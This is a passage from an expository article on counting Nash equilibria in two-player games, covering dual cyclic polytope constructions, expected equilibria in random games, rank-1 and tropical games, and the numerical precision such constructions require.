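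The proof by triangles and tetrahedra fails for eight rows. A string can then contain 011110 twice, so the triangles overlap and exclude too few vertices. For 8 × 8 games, this method gives an upper bound of 408 pairs, while the swap labelling gives 384. An exhaustive computer search, which took nine days on a laptop, showed that 384 is the maximum for dual cyclic polytopes. By symmetry, one label can stay fixed, which leaves 15! labellings, about 1.3 trillion. The next best labelling, which reverses the first four labels and swaps the rest in pairs, gives 308. The difference of 76 is the number of pairs in the 6 × 6 game, and the paper proves that these two labellings always differ by the number of pairs for two fewer strategies per player.

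The paper states two conjectures for all even m and n:

- For dual cyclic polytopes, the swap labelling gives the most equilibria, and it is the only labelling that does so, apart from its rotations and reversals.
- No nondegenerate m × n game of any kind has more equilibria than this construction.

If the second conjecture is true, the maximum number of equilibria in a 6 × 6 game is 75. There is much less evidence for this conjecture, because there are too many other dual-neighborly polytopes to search.

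### The number of equilibria in random games

Games with randomly drawn payoffs have far fewer equilibria. A cell of an m × n game is a pure equilibrium if the row player's payoff is the largest of the m in its column and the column player's payoff is the largest of the n in its row. If all the payoffs are independent draws from one continuous distribution, this has probability 1/(mn), so the expected number of pure equilibria is 1 for every size of game. As the game grows, the distribution of this number approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, a result restated in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* (2025). About 37 percent of large random games therefore have no pure equilibrium.

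McLennan and Berg (2005), in *Asymptotic expected number of Nash equilibria of two-player normal form games*, calculated the expected number of mixed equilibria for payoffs from a normal distribution. Roberts, in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*, restates their formula by support size. For n × n games, the expected number of equilibria with k strategies per player is

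C(n, k)² · (1/4)ᵏ⁻¹ · q².

The first factor counts the pairs of supports. For each pair, we solve the equations that make one player's k strategies equally good, and the opponent's k probabilities must all come out positive. Before we scale them to sum to 1, every pattern of signs is equally likely, and two of the 2ᵏ patterns work, namely all positive and all negative. Each player therefore passes with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which gives the second factor. The number q is the probability that none of a player's other n − k strategies has a higher payoff:

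q = √(k/2π) ∫ F(t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ e^(−kt²/2) dt,

where F(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

For 3 × 3 games, the formula gives an average of 1 pure equilibrium, 9/16 equilibria with two strategies per player and 1/16 completely mixed equilibria, for a total of 1.625. The maximum is 7. For 4 × 4 games, the average is about 2.1 and the maximum is 15. For large n, the average grows like 1.325ⁿ, and in most equilibria each player uses about 32 percent of their strategies. *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games* had earlier estimated the number of equilibria with methods from the physics of disordered systems, and found that equilibria with one particular payoff vastly outnumber the others.

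The number of equilibria depends on how the players' interests are related. A random zero-sum game has only one equilibrium. Roberts studied games in which both players get the same payoff, drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. A 100 × 100 game of this kind has about 2.66 × 10¹⁶ equilibria on average, and the average for n × n games grows like 1.457ⁿ. The maximum for any n × n game in which the players' payoffs are equal is 2ⁿ − 1, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for n = 100.

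Even when a random game has many equilibria, it is usually easy to find one, because an equilibrium with small supports is likely to exist. *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* uses this to give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds an equilibrium of a random n × n game in O(n³ log log n) steps.

### Special classes of games

A simple payoff structure does not prevent a game from having many equilibria. A polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium of a rank-1 game, but *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* showed that such games can have exponentially many equilibria, answering a question of Kannan and Theobald. In one n × n example, the row player's payoff matrix A has entry 2·3ⁱ⁺ʲ in row i and column j if i < j, 9ⁱ if i = j and 0 if i > j, and the column player's matrix B is the transpose of A. For n = 3, the rows of A are (9, 54, 162), (0, 81, 486) and (0,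 0, 729). Every entry of A + B is 2·3ⁱ⁺ʲ, so the game has rank 1.

We write the probabilities as yⱼ = zⱼ/3ʲ, so the payoff of row i is 3ⁱ(zᵢ + 2(zᵢ₊₁ + … + zₙ)). For any nonempty set S of strategies, we can make these payoffs equal on S by solving for the z's from the last strategy in S to the first. Since the powers of 3 more than double at each step, all the z's in S are positive and the rows outside S have lower payoffs. Both players can therefore use S in equilibrium, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, as many as in the coordination game.

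*Tropical games* have an exact formula for the number of equilibria. Tropical arithmetic replaces the sum of two numbers by their maximum and the product by their sum. Allamigeon, Gaubert and Meunier (2020), in *Tropical complementarity problems and Nash equilibria*, study the linear complementarity problem in this arithmetic. The formula uses a diagram with an arrow from each row or column to the other player's best response to it. Each strategy has one outgoing arrow, so each connected piece of the diagram contains exactly one cycle. In a nondegenerate game, each nonempty collection of cycles gives one equilibrium, so a diagram with κ pieces has 2^κ − 1 equilibria.

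A cycle contains at least one row and one column, so κ is at most the smaller of m and n. The Quint–Shubik bound, which fails for ordinary games, therefore holds for tropical games. Allamigeon and colleagues also prove that the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes a number of steps linear in the size of a tropical game.

Some ordinary games behave in the same way because their largest payoffs outweigh the others in every sum. This happens whenever A and B have no negative entries, the largest entry in each column of A is more than m − 1 times any other entry in that column, and the largest entry in each row of B is more than n − 1 times any other entry in that row. For example, the diagram of the coordination game has n cycles, each with one row and one column, which again gives 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. In the version of matching pennies with payoffs 0 and 1, all four strategies form a single cycle, so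 there is one equilibrium.

### Precision of the payoffs

Some of the games with exponentially long Lemke–Howson paths, also built from dual cyclic polytopes, can be solved in polynomial time by a different algorithm. *Complexity of the Gale String Problem for Equilibrium Computation in Games* (Casetti, 2016) considers unit vector games in which P is a dual cyclic polytope. For even m, the ones in the string of a vertex form m/2 pairs of neighbouring positions, with the string treated as a circle. We can draw a graph with one node for each of the m labels and an edge between the labels of every two neighbouring facets. A vertex has all m labels exactly when its pairs correspond to a *perfect matching*, which is a set of m/2 edges that together meet every node once. The artificial equilibrium gives one perfect matching, and a polynomial-time algorithm by Jack Edmonds can find another, which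 gives a Nash equilibrium.

Games based on dual cyclic polytopes are also unlikely to arise in practice, because they need very precise payoffs. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel warn of this "numerical brittleness" at the end of their 2026 paper. The coordinates on the moment curve are powers of t up to tᵐ, so the payoffs vary greatly in size, and rounding them can change which vertices exist. For even m, using the curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …) instead keeps all the coordinates between −1 and 1. Its values must still be rounded to fractions, and calculations for small m suggest that the number of digits needed grows in proportion to m.

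In the 6 × 6 game, for example, the payoff of 6,468 in the equilibrium described above is a small difference between two terms of about 250,000. If we lower the row player's payoff in row 3 and column 9 by 2 percent, from 451,176 to about 442,150, the column player must use column 9 with probability 0.581 instead of 0.571 to make rows 3 and 4 equally good. Against this mixture, row 6 gives about 14,000 and rows 3 and 4 only about 10,800, so the equilibrium disappears.
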